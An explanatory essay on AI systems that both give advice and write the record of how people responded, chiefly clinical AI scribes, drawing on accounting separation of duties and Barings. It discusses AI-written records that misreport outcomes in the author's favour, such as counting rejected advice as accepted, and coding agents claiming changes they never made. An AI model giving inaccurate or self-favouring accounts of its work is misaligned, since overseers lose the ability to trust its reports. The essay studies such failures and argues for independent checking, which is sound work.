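# Separation of Duties When One AI System Both Advises and Keeps the Record

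## What happens when the adviser also writes the record

Some AI systems advise a person and then record what the person did with the advice. A clinical assistant, for example, may suggest a drug during a consultation and afterwards draft the note, including whether the doctor prescribed it. The adviser is the system, or the part of it, that gives a person a recommendation, a draft or an answer. The recorder is whatever writes and keeps the account of the advice and the person's response, which may be to accept, change, reject, question or ignore the advice. Accountants have long separated handling money from keeping the books. A similar worry arises here because the only account of how people received the advice may come from the system that gave it.

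Products that fill both roles are already widely used in medicine. Abridge (2026), which started with software for writing clinical notes, announced in June that its platform suggests topics for discussion during a visit and answers clinicians' questions, then drafts the note, billing codes and orders for the clinician to review. More than 300 health systems use it, for over 100 million conversations a year. Microsoft says the Facilitator agent in Teams answers meeting participants' questions, writes the notes and summarises the key decisions. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found that a small but growing number of police departments in the state use software that drafts officers' incident reports. Coding agents change a program and then write the change description that human reviewers rely on.

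### From advice to later use

Four steps connect a piece of advice to its consequences: the adviser gives the advice, the person responds, the recorder makes an entry, and somebody later uses that entry. The advice and response are often over within minutes, and anyone who was not present then depends on the entry to learn what happened.

People later use the entry for different purposes. A manager may use it to judge whether the system gives good advice. A court may use it to settle a dispute. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) describes the patient's chart as the evidence that carries the most weight in a malpractice case, ahead of what the parties remember. Developers may use the entry to train the next version of the system. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (Togunwa and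 Platt, 2026) points out that clinicians' notes are used in quality measures, risk models and new AI tools. The next doctor or nurse reads the entry to find out what has already happened.

Sometimes the adviser draws on the record it wrote. Matt Troup, who works on clinical strategy at Abridge, explained in Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands clinical decision support solution with UpToDate partnership* that clinicians can put questions to the system "in the same workflow where the note gets generated", and that the system uses the transcripts and the notes it has just written as context for its answers. It can therefore base its next advice on a mistake in its own notes.

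In a hypothetical clinic, an AI assistant suggests a treatment in 1,000 consultations a month, writes the note of each one, and reports to the manager how often the clinicians accepted its suggestions. They accept 800 and reject the other 200, so an accurate report would give an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. If the assistant records one rejection as an acceptance, the report will show 801 acceptances and 199 rejections. The total is still 1,000, and the manager has no way to notice the error because her figures come from the same notes.

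### Event logs and written records

The entry at the third step can take two forms. One is an event log, which ordinary software records as events happen, without a model writing any of it. Hospital record systems keep such a log in the background. Tewfik and colleagues describe it as recording who opened a chart, when, from where and what they did there, down to viewing or printing a page. The log can show whether a doctor saw an important note immediately or hours later, and whether someone changed an entry after first writing it.

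A written record is an account that a person or a model composes afterwards, such as a clinical note, meeting minutes or a work report. It is easy to mistake for a recording when software produces it automatically from one. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, writes that such a draft is "not a direct record of the encounter" and describes the stages that produce it. A microphone picks up the sound, and the device turns it into numbers. Speech recognition turns the numbers into a transcript, choosing a likely wording where the audio would support several. Other software identifies who was speaking. A language model then writes the note from the transcript and formatting instructions, one likely continuation at a time.

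Each stage works only on what the previous stage produced. A shake of the head or a doctor's unspoken reason for rejecting a suggestion never reaches the transcript. A doctor's question can end up in the note as something the patient reported. Omissions are the most common fault, making up roughly three-quarters of all errors in a simulated test of five products that Kuhn cites. They are also hard to catch on review because there is no incorrect text to notice.

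The event log avoids these problems but contains much less. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* explains that hospital logs capture click-based actions that display or modify patient data. A doctor who reads a suggestion, tells the patient "let's leave that for now" and moves on has clicked nothing. If she orders a different drug, the log contains the order but doesn't link it to the suggestion she passed over, unless the designers built in an event for that. Tewfik and colleagues add that vendors log different things in different detail, and that the logs contain inaccuracies. In the invented clinic, a log might show that 1,000 suggestions appeared on screen, but the split into 800 and 200 would have to come from the notes.

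A language model usually writes the record because people respond to advice in ordinary speech, often with a reason attached, and somebody has to turn the conversation into half a page that a colleague can read. Language models can do that easily, and one that advised during the consultation already has the transcript, so having it write the note as well takes little extra work. The two roles have probably merged more because of this convenience than because anyone decided that one system should hold both.

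### What an investigator would need to know

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented case to show what happens when such a record comes under scrutiny. A health system introduces NoteAssist, a language-model assistant for primary care. When a visit closes, NoteAssist drafts a summary and a suggested follow-up plan, which the clinician can accept, edit or overwrite. The health system presents NoteAssist as only a documentation aid, but a suggested follow-up plan is advice, and it is in the same document as the record.

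Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of cases with late follow-up of abnormal laboratory results or scans. In many of them, the clinician had used NoteAssist. The assistant may have omitted recommendations, applied stock templates to patients they did not fit, or made clinicians too ready to accept the default plan. Investigators cannot tell from the signed notes which of these happened. They would need to know which version of the assistant was running at each visit, with which prompt templates and settings, and when those changed. They would also need to know which kinds of medicine the training and evaluation data covered, who approved the move from a few early users to wider use, and how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments, these facts are scattered across vendor documentation,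 configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

Only the figure for minimal edits concerns the clinicians' response, and it may be the hardest to recover because a signed note contains just the final text. If the hospital kept the draft, somebody can compare the two versions. Otherwise, the note doesn't show whether the clinician rewrote the draft completely or left it untouched. In a real case, EFF, a digital-rights group, found that the police-report tool Draft One saves neither its draft nor the later edited versions. Even if the hospital kept the draft, an unedited note doesn't show whether the clinician agreed with every line or read none of them.

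Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a chronological record of technical changes and the human decisions that authorised them, designed to make later tampering detectable. The hospital could use it to find out when a prompt changed and who approved the change. Ojewale and colleagues say that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, and that the hospital would still have to review the charts. When they return to NoteAssist at the end of the paper, the trail covers whether the hospital required clinicians to review the drafts. The framework addresses how often clinicians actually did so only through a general requirement to link the model's outputs to the decisions that followed.

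Public descriptions of AI agents give few signs of an independent check on the accounts agents give of their own actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 research papers, technical documents and governance sources. Thirty-seven clearly described some trace of what the agent did, but only four clearly described a checker separate from the component that acted. They worry that the system that took an action may also explain and validate it, and that a short summary can hide where the decisive step occurred. A single coder judged a purposive sample, and builders may have controls they do not publish, so the counts reflect what outsiders can see and are weak evidence of how common independent checking is.

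### Four faults

Any of four faults could cause a wrong figure in the clinic's monthly report. None requires intent on the system's part, and each needs a different remedy.

The simplest problem is an error in writing the entry. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft note in which cardiologists found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer treatment. It also reports that the heart drug nebivolol came out as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". The remedy is to check the entry against the recording or transcript while somebody still remembers the conversation. Random errors do not necessarily cancel out in the totals. Suppose patients accept the advice 800 times and reject it 200 times, and the clinic's assistant gets 5 per cent of entries wrong in each direction. Then 40 acceptances become rejections and 10 rejections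 become acceptances, so the report shows 770 accepted and makes the advice look less popular than it was.

Errors that favour the author have the opposite effect. If the same 5 per cent error rate affects only the rejections, the report shows 810. A self-favouring record presents its author's advice or work as better, or better received, than the source shows. Software may seem immune to this. Lesley Montgomery, a product manager quoted in Microsoft's *Transforming meetings*, contrasts human note-takers, who write from their own perspective, with Facilitator, which "doesn't bring any partialities".

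A record can favour its author even if the author has no motive to distort it. Before automatic charting, anaesthetists wrote down a patient's readings by hand and used their discretion about what to enter. Real readings fluctuate, but these charts often showed almost no variation. The "train tracks", as they were known, passed as evidence of a well-conducted anaesthetic. Tewfik and colleagues trace the smoothing to anaesthetists' beliefs about how a body ought to respond, so anaesthetists could make their own work look better without intending to deceive. A language model could do something similar. Kuhn lists overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns among the known faults of generated notes. If the familiar pattern is that the patient gets the suggested treatment, completing it favours the adviser.

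Some measurements exist for a related problem, which is how accurately coding agents describe their own work. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and flagged 1.7 per cent as having descriptions that matched the code badly. The rate is rough, because their automatic score found only about 55 per cent of the mismatches that human annotators had marked in a test sample. Of the 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand, 45 per cent claimed changes that the agent had never made and 22 per cent left out significant changes. Claiming work that was never done makes the agent look better, but they also advise reviewers to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these descriptions were plans that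 the agent wrote first and never updated. The study does not show how accurately a system records what a person said in reply to it.

Checking whether the record is biased requires a second account that the adviser did not write. Having the same model review the record may not be enough. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker with the same model and evidence can share the blind spots of the system it checks.

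The third fault is later alteration of an entry that may have been accurate when it was written. Often the person changing it has a good reason. Any participant can edit Facilitator's notes during and after a meeting, and Microsoft describes the notes as updating while the group's views change, so an objection from early in the meeting may be gone by the end. In other cases the motive is in doubt. Tewfik and colleagues recount the case of Jose Vargas, who needed an amputation after foot surgery in 2012 and sued. He asked for the audit trail behind his medical records to authenticate them, and the hospital objected. The remedy for alteration is a tamper-evident log, which lets others detect later changes to its entries. It doesn't correct the first two faults, because the line about chemotherapy would remain in such a log unchanged.

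Drift is a gradual change in the advice, the people or the recording that alters what the figures mean. Suppose the clinic's reported acceptance rate climbs from 80 to 85 per cent over half a year. The advice may have improved, the doctors may have stopped reading it closely, or an update may have changed how the model records a hesitant "maybe". Any one note could still pass inspection. Togunwa and Platt argue that small shifts in the phrasing of AI-written notes, or in what they omit, can spread into quality dashboards, alerts, billing and predictive models. They add that such errors may be harder to notice than a clinician's own because they are more uniform across notes. They want health systems to monitor routinely for drift. For the clinic, that would mean sampling consultations every month and comparing the notes with what the doctors did, using the same method each time.

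## Separation of duties in accounting and computer security

The manager of the hypothetical clinic cannot check how often doctors accepted the assistant's advice, because the assistant also wrote the only record of their responses. Accountants guard against this kind of problem through separation of duties, dividing a transaction among several people so that nobody can both carry it out and control its record. Computer scientists later adapted the rule for software. Both professions worried mainly about dishonest employees, but some of the reasons for the rule also apply to an AI system, even though it has no debts to pay off or job to lose.

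### Authorisation, custody, recording and reconciliation

Suppose a company buys a van. A director approves the purchase, the transport manager takes delivery and holds the keys, and a bookkeeper enters the van in the accounts. At the end of the year, someone who did none of these things compares the accounts with the bank statement and the vans in the car park. Accountants call these duties authorisation, custody, recording and reconciliation. They call two duties incompatible if one person holding both could make a mistake or steal something and then hide it.

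*Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, contains a similar list. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "error, misuse, or fraud", although the fuller guidance a few pages later omits error and mentions only fraud, waste and abuse.

GAO also sets three aims for records. Completeness means that every transaction that took place is recorded, accuracy means that the details are right and timely, and validity means that every recorded transaction took place. Managers can apply the same aims to nonfinancial decisions. In the clinic, a note that leaves out a rejected suggestion is incomplete, and one that records a rejected suggestion as accepted is invalid because the acceptance never took place.

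### A £500 theft

A wholesaler's customers owe it £10,000 at the start of a month and pay £8,000 during the month. One bookkeeper receives the payments, banks them, keeps the customers' accounts and can write off debts she doesn't expect customers to pay. She pockets £500 in cash from one customer, banks the other £7,500 and writes off the £500 as a bad debt.

The books balance. They show £10,000 owed, less £7,500 received and £500 written off, which leaves £2,000. The customers actually owe £2,000, so nobody receives a wrong bill or complains. The bank statement and the cash book both show deposits of £7,500. The owner sees only a £500 bad debt, which is ordinary for a wholesaler.

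Now suppose that a cashier receives the payments, the bookkeeper keeps the accounts, the sales manager approves write-offs and the owner reconciles the figures. If the cashier pockets £500 and reports £7,500, the accounts show £2,500 outstanding, and a customer who has already paid gets a reminder. The cashier can't prevent the reminder without a colleague's help. The bookkeeper could enter a false payment, but then the accounts would show receipts of £8,000 while the bank showed £7,500, and the owner would find the gap. The sales manager could write off the debt, but he would have to explain why a customer who always pays suddenly couldn't.

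Like the false acceptance in the clinic's report, the false write-off puts one item in the wrong category but leaves the total correct. Once the duties are split, the owner can catch the theft because she has figures from people who could not write each other's entries.

### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after unauthorised trading at its Singapore subsidiary lost £827 million. Nick Leeson, the subsidiary's general manager and head trader, had hidden the losses since 1992. This was easier because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) sets out the official inquiry's findings, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, summarised them for Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

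Leeson had permission to make low-risk trades. When contracts on Japan's Nikkei share index had slightly different prices in Singapore and Osaka, he could buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the other. He also made large bets on which way prices would move, and he recorded them in account 88888, which the Singapore office had set up for correcting errors. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry's report, describes how in July 1992 he had a consultant remove this account from the daily reports to London.

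He also used the account to create false profits. He traded between account 88888 and an account for the authorised business at the market price, then had his settlement staff enter a different price in the books. On 25 January 1995, for example, he traded 10,047 contracts at 18,220 points, but the books showed 18,318. Each point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the 98-point difference gave the authorised business a false profit of about 492 million yen and added the same amount to the losses in account 88888. The inquiry's comparison of reported and actual results shows that the figures that reached London were a self-favouring record.

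| Period | Result Leeson reported | Actual result | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million profit | £21 million loss | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million profit | £185 million loss | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million profit | £619 million loss | £827 million |

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) adds that closing the remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million. The group had capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994, so it might have survived if its managers had discovered the loss then instead of two months later.

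Leeson could falsify his trading results, but he still needed real money. Futures exchanges require traders to deposit cash, known as margin, and to add more when their positions lose value. Most of the money came from London. According to Clarke's statement in Hansard, the bank sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. Managers generally thought the money was going to clients as loans. They did not ask why they were apparently lending more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral.

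Reconciliation would have exposed this. London could have used a standard program to calculate the margin due on the positions Leeson reported, and seen that he was asking for far more. It could also have compared the payments with what clients owed. *Not Just One Man* recounts that by 24 February the bank had recovered from clients only $50 million of the $540 million it had sent to Singapore on their behalf. Dattatreya and Kalmijn (2006), in a banking magazine, put the gap London could not explain at $26–35 million in 1993, $176 million in 1994 and $565 million in the first two months of 1995. Staff in London had discussed the gap as early as 1993.

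In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors called Leeson's position "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques and signing off the exchange and bank reconciliations, but he continued to do all of it. When the Singapore exchange wrote in January 1995 to complain about a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, Leeson's superior let him draft the reply.

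Splitting the duties alone might not have saved Barings. London received a daily file of margin figures that still included account 88888, but nobody analysed it. Clarke also told Parliament that no one at the bank had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities at any time in 1994. An independent record is of little use unless someone is assigned to compare it with the other record, and a clinic that keeps an event log but never opens it has much the same problem London had.

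### Reviewing one's own work

Accountants also separate duties where they expect everyone to be honest. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code many countries have adopted, lists five threats to an accountant's judgement, with self-review separate from self-interest. A self-review threat is the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement by themselves or colleagues in their firm when their current work relies on it.

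Suppose an accountant values a company's warehouse at £2 million for its books in the autumn, then audits those books in the spring. Even if she gains nothing from the figure, she will probably find the same reasoning convincing again, and if she overlooked a crack in the foundations the first time, she has no particular reason to look for it now.

Section 201 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act outlaws one form of self-review by forbidding an accounting firm to keep a public company's books while auditing it. Congress passed the act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The section also bars the auditor from several related services, such as designing the client's financial information systems or valuing its assets. These bans cover the whole firm, so one team cannot keep the books for another team to audit.

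The international code is more permissive for audit clients in which the public has less at stake. It lets an auditor's firm do their bookkeeping if the work is routine or mechanical and the firm deals with any remaining threat to its independence. Routine work requires little or no professional judgement. An example is entering a payment in a category that the client has already chosen. The same distinction applies to records of advice. Logging a doctor's click on "reject" requires no judgement about what the doctor meant, but summarising a hesitant conversation as "patient agreed to start treatment" requires a lot. It therefore matters more in the second case whether the model that writes the record also recommended the treatment.

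### Clark and Wilson's rules for business data

In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson argued that computer security had taken too much from the military, which cares most about secrecy. Businesses care more about whether their data is right. The *Handbook of Information Security Management* identifies the well-formed transaction and separation of duties as the two main elements of the model they proposed.

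A well-formed transaction lets users change important data only through approved programs that leave the data consistent. A program for transferring £100, for instance, always takes the money from one account and adds it to another. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and whoever draws up the list must assign incompatible steps to different people. The person who certifies a program may not run it. Each program must also write enough information to an append-only log for somebody to reconstruct what happened.

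These precautions keep the data internally consistent, but consistent books can still be false, as the wholesaler's were. Clark and Wilson therefore wanted businesses to check the data against the world as well. *Commercial Security*, a set of notes on the model, explains that a stock list or a ledger has a physical counterpart, so staff can count the boxes in the warehouse or the money in the till and see whether the figures match.

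The model also requires an approved program to check information from outside, such as typed text, and either convert it into a valid entry or reject it before the system may rely on it. In the clinic, the outside information is the doctor's spoken response, and the language model converts it. An auditor can certify that an inventory program rejects a negative number of boxes. Certifying that the language model will always interpret "let's leave that for now" correctly is much harder, because the right answer depends on what the doctor meant.

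### Static and dynamic separation

Many organisations give staff access to computer systems according to their roles. Under static separation, nobody may hold two incompatible roles. If Ana has the role of entering payments, she cannot also have the role of approving them. Under dynamic separation, Ana may hold both roles but may not use them together. The simplest version stops her from using both in the same session. A stricter version checks each payment's history, so that she can approve payments Ben entered but not those she entered herself.

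Dynamic separation suits offices that cannot spare a full-time approver. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that the US Defense Department's security criteria could not enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. They considered its rules, which included separation of duties, sensible, but the product met neither the Defense Department's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's. This suggests that an organisation can separate duties well without following any one formal model.

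### Keeping administrators away from the logs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists safeguards for computer systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify the duties it needs to keep apart and to set people's access to match. One of its examples is that the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions. Otherwise, an administrator could give himself access to the payroll and then erase the log entry recording it.

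NIST's control AU-9, *Protection of Audit Information*, requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert somebody if it detects any of these. *Audit Management*, a guide to a related requirement, gives the example of a junior administrator who looks after some of a company's infrastructure but may not review its audit logs, delete them or change their settings. Stricter versions of AU-9 include writing the log to media that nobody can overwrite, which Open Security Architecture lists, and requiring two people to approve any deletion.

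NIST's control for protecting audit logs (AU-9) applies to systems of every impact level, but its control for separation of duties (AC-5) applies only to those of moderate or high impact. A small organisation with a low-impact system therefore has to protect its logs even if it has too few people to separate duties.

Neither control would necessarily catch a false note in the clinic. AU-9 concerns unauthorised changes, and the assistant is authorised to write the note. AC-5 could help, but only if the clinic decided that advising and recording needed to be separated.

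### Collusion, cost and small offices

Separation fails if people on both sides of the division work together. The cashier and the bookkeeper at the wholesaler could not agree on a false payment without the owner noticing, but the cashier and the sales manager could steal £500 and give a plausible excuse for writing it off. GAO acknowledges that separating duties cannot guarantee that managers won't override controls, because two or more employees may collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs a step, so that a thief could not know in advance whose help to seek. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* similarly recommends rotating the people who give the two approvals for deleting audit records.

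Extra staff also cost money. Dattatreya and Kalmijn report that Barings considered a separate back-office manager in Singapore too expensive. The saving was tiny compared with the £827 million the bank lost through Nick Leeson, but most small branches don't employ someone who would cause such a loss. A business with three employees may not have enough people to divide the work.

A business that cannot split the duties can use compensating controls to reduce the risk. The owner might open the bank statements herself, approve every write-off above £100, or make the bookkeeper take two weeks' holiday while somebody else does the books. GAO likewise tells agencies to design alternative controls when they have too few staff to separate duties. It generally prefers measures that prevent a problem to those that find it afterwards, and notes that finding a problem helps only if somebody corrects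 it in time.

A compensating control also has to check the part of the record that could be false. When the wholesaler's owner telephones her customers, she has to ask what they paid. If she asks what they owe, their answers will add up to £2,000 and she will learn nothing. In the clinic, the manager would have to ask doctors what they did with the assistant's suggestions. Asking only whether they received them would confirm all 1,000 entries and reveal none of the false acceptances.

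### Which reasons apply to an AI system

The 2024 draft of GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* lists three factors that are often present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify what they do. Separation of duties mainly reduces opportunity, and it can do so without anyone knowing the motive. The inquiry into Barings could not determine why Leeson acted as he did, but it readily identified what had made his deception easier.

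The argument about opportunity applies most directly to AI systems. An assistant that both advises and writes the only record can produce a false entry that nobody is in a position to notice, whether the cause is a bad microphone, a careless prompt or something more like self-interest.

The argument from error also applies here. Suppose the clinic's report contains ten false acceptances, and a second person compares every note with what the doctor did and catches nine errors out of ten. On average, one false acceptance remains. This calculation applies whatever caused the assistant's mistakes, but it depends on the checker noticing what the assistant missed.

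Self-review is risky even for an honest accountant because of human habits such as attachment to a conclusion already reached. Only measurement can show whether a language model has a similar tendency. Even without that tendency, a model that got the doctor's words wrong while advising could repeat the mistake when it writes the note from the same transcript. That risk is reason enough to want a second source, but it doesn't show that the model favours itself.

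Separation of duties can deter a cashier from stealing because it raises her odds of getting caught. She risks dismissal and prosecution, and has to worry that any colleague she approaches will report her. There is no good reason to assume that a clinical assistant will write more accurate notes because somebody might check them. Separation does give the clinic a better chance of finding and correcting the assistant's errors, but the clinic has to pay for actual comparisons and cannot rely on the possibility of a check to prevent errors.

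Similarly, two employees must agree to collude, which takes trust and leaves both exposed, but two copies of one model can produce matching errors without any agreement. Access controls may not reveal the problem, because they treat an adviser and a recorder with different user names as two users even if the same model is behind both. Rotating staff doesn't help if each new account also runs that model.

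The people around the system may still have ordinary motives. A company that sells the assistant benefits from a high acceptance rate, as does the manager who persuaded the clinic to buy it. Either could choose a definition that counts a suggestion as accepted whenever the doctor says nothing about it. Developers could also unintentionally bias the notes, for example by training the model to write notes that show its advice being followed. The traditional case for separation applies unchanged to the company and the manager, but extending it to the training process would require evidence that training does bias the notes in this way.

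Reconciliation is harder to transfer than any of these, because a doctor's decision to ignore a suggestion often leaves nothing to check the record against. The wholesaler's owner, by contrast, can look at the bank statement months later, and a stock-taker can return to the warehouse. If the doctor prescribed a drug, the manager can compare the pharmacy's order with the note, although the order doesn't show whether the suggestion influenced her. If she prescribed nothing, the clinic needs some other trace of her response, such as a recording or a button she pressed at the time, and has to arrange for it before the consultation begins.

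## How a summary can change what a person decided

A clinic can keep a recording of every consultation and still get the wrong idea of what its doctors decided, because most people will read the note and never play the recording. The note is a summary, and anyone who summarises a conversation can lose or distort part of it, even a secretary with no stake in the advice. Having a different AI system write the note would not remove these errors, which are in addition to any tendency of AI agents to describe their own work too favourably.

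Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary says only what its source supports. The examples below come from *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI scribes, which are software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A note contradicts its source if it says the patient has had symptoms for a week when they have had them for a year. It contains an unsupported addition, which researchers often call a hallucination, if it states "no chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain. It has an omission if it leaves out something important in the source, such as the patient's need to urinate at night.

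A note can be faithful to the conversation and still be false. If a patient gives the wrong dose of a drug she takes at home, a faithful note will repeat her mistake. An unsupported addition can also be true. For example, a patient may have no chest pain even though nothing in the conversation gives grounds for writing that in the note.

### A conditional yes

Suppose a patient with diabetes visits the clinic and mentions that she has cut down on alcohol. The AI assistant suggests starting metformin, a common diabetes drug, at 500 milligrams a day, with a follow-up visit in two weeks. The doctor replies, "Yes, if the kidney test is normal," but the result isn't back yet. The patient asks whether the tablets will upset her stomach, and the doctor tells her to take them with food. Afterwards, the assistant writes in the note that the "Doctor agreed to start metformin."

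Doctors check kidney function because metformin can build up to dangerous levels when the kidneys work poorly. A colleague who reads "agreed" could start the drug before the test result arrives. If the result is abnormal and the doctor never prescribes metformin, the clinic's monthly report will still count the advice as accepted.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in dialogue summaries into ten types. Five concern the structure of the conversation, such as who spoke and in what order, and five concern what someone said in a single turn. All ten could occur in a note of this consultation.

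| What the note contains | Error type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor agreed to start metformin." | Changed meaning and missed conversation | A conditional answer became unconditional, and the condition is missing |
| "Kidney test normal." | Changed meaning | A condition became a result |
| "Start metformin in two weeks." | Wrong linking | Two weeks was the time until the follow-up visit |
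| "Doctor ordered an eye test." | Extrinsic conversation | Nobody mentioned an eye test |
| "Assistant suggested metformin because dieting had failed." | Extrinsic context | Nobody gave this reason |
| "Patient said yes, if the kidney test is normal." | Speaker misattribution | The doctor said it |
| "Doctor advised taking the tablets with food, then said yes to metformin if the kidney test is normal." | Wrong turn sequence | The advice about food came later |
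| "Patient has cut down on alcohol." | Viewpoint distortion | The patient's own account became a fact |
| "He will check the result," about the doctor | Speaker identity bias | Nothing in the conversation showed the doctor's sex |
| Nothing about the patient's question | Missed turn | A whole turn has disappeared |

"Agreed" gets two labels because it leaves out the condition and changes the meaning of what remains. An omission can therefore make a summary unfaithful. The rest of the note would still be correct without the advice about food, but removing the condition from the "yes" changes the decision.

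Ramnath and colleagues had people check 192 summaries for errors. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, had written the summaries from conversations between a person and an AI assistant. About 70 per cent contained at least one contradiction, addition or similar distortion, and 21 per cent stated a speaker's claim as fact. Thirty per cent left out at least one whole turn, most often from the middle of the conversation.

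### Checking a summary claim by claim

FactCC, which researchers at Salesforce published in 2019, was an early attempt to check summaries automatically. They took sentences from news articles, corrupted some by swapping names or numbers or adding a "not", and trained a model to tell which sentences still matched the article. FActScore, from 2023, split biographies written by language models into short factual claims, often several to a sentence, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58 per cent for ChatGPT.

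The same method works for a clinical note, with the transcript in place of Wikipedia. A checker, now usually another language model, splits the note into claims, tests each one against the transcript and divides the number of supported claims by the total. Suppose a note on the metformin consultation makes four claims: the assistant suggested metformin, the doctor agreed to start it, the patient asked about her stomach, and the doctor advised taking the tablets with food. The transcript supports three, so the note scores 75 per cent.

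If the assistant now deletes the claim that the doctor agreed, the transcript supports all three remaining claims and the score rises to 100 per cent. The note no longer contains the doctor's response, but the score can't reflect this because the checker only tests claims that are in the note.

To find omissions, the checker has to work in the other direction, listing the claims in the transcript and looking for each one in the note. Someone must then decide which claims matter, since a note that repeated everything would be as long as the conversation. When Ramnath and colleagues counted any missing detail apart from greetings, 73 per cent of the summaries had an omission, compared with 30 per cent when they counted only missing turns. They call the stricter standard unrealistic, but only that standard would catch the missing kidney test, because the note still includes the doctor's turn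 as "agreed".

A checker can also pass a claim that it should reject. The doctor did say yes, so a lenient checker might decide that the transcript supports "agreed". Ramnath and colleagues tested four language models on finding each type of error. Each model's score was the average of the share of faulty summaries it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-5 scored 83 per cent on missed turns but only 55 per cent on changed meaning, where the other three scored between 48 and 52 per cent. The human annotators had been fairly strict about changed meaning, which may explain part of the gap, and newer models may do better. Still, a clinic should test an automatic checker on conditional answers before relying on it.

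### Error rates in clinical notes

Draper and colleagues gave recordings of eight simulated consultations to seven commercial AI scribes between August 2024 and January 2025, then compared the notes with transcripts that people had checked. Every product made errors. Of all the errors, 83.8 per cent were omissions, 8.3 per cent were contradictions and 7.8 per cent were unsupported additions. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products.

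Four doctors rated each error from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (potentially fatal). Only 5.3 per cent of omissions were serious, meaning they scored 4 or more, compared with about 18 per cent of contradictions and additions. But omissions were so common that they still made up most of the serious errors. Of every 100 errors, about 84 were omissions, and four or five of those were serious, compared with about three of the other 16. Checking only the claims that appear in a summary would therefore miss about 60 per cent of the serious errors.

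The scribes made the most errors where the doctor was unsure. The median was five errors in the rash consultation, where the diagnosis was uncertain and the patient needed further tests, and zero in the headache consultation, where the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan. Eight consultations are too few to show that uncertainty caused the errors, but the pattern is worrying for a record of how people respond to advice, because hesitant and conditional answers are the hardest to classify.

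*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts, usually within hours of the visit. They found omissions in 18 per cent, invented content in 11.5 per cent, and remarks that the scribe had misreported or credited to the wrong person in 9.3 per cent. The omission rate is much lower than in the simulated consultations, probably because the doctors worked from memory and counted an omission only when they would have put the missing information in the note themselves.

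Most of these errors were minor, such as a note that mentioned the patient's ability to use a computer. However, 19 of the 356 drafts, or 5.3 per cent, contained an error that the doctor considered a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another included an incorrect instruction to stay on the current dose of metformin. At that rate, about 53 of the hypothetical clinic's 1,000 notes a month would contain a serious error before the doctors corrected them.

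The Davis doctors also found a version of the kidney-test error. A doctor had told a patient to continue a medicine under certain conditions, but the draft said "take for one month". The doctor rated this 2 out of 5. Omitting such conditions can be much more dangerous than that, depending on the drug and the patient.

Some scribes also add advice. Four of the seven products that Draper and colleagues tested once suggested a diagnosis that the doctor had not proposed. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 scribes the province had approved, each on two simulated conversations. All 20 had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine made up information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient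 information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). A later reader could easily think the doctor had recommended or accepted such a treatment.

Will Falk, a health consultant in Toronto, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the Ontario tests concerned products from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". The figures from Draper and Taylor are equally old, so they are a poor guide to how often today's products make errors. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that scribes require users to confirm they have reviewed each note. This may get more doctors to read their notes, but it won't remind them of a condition the note leaves out.

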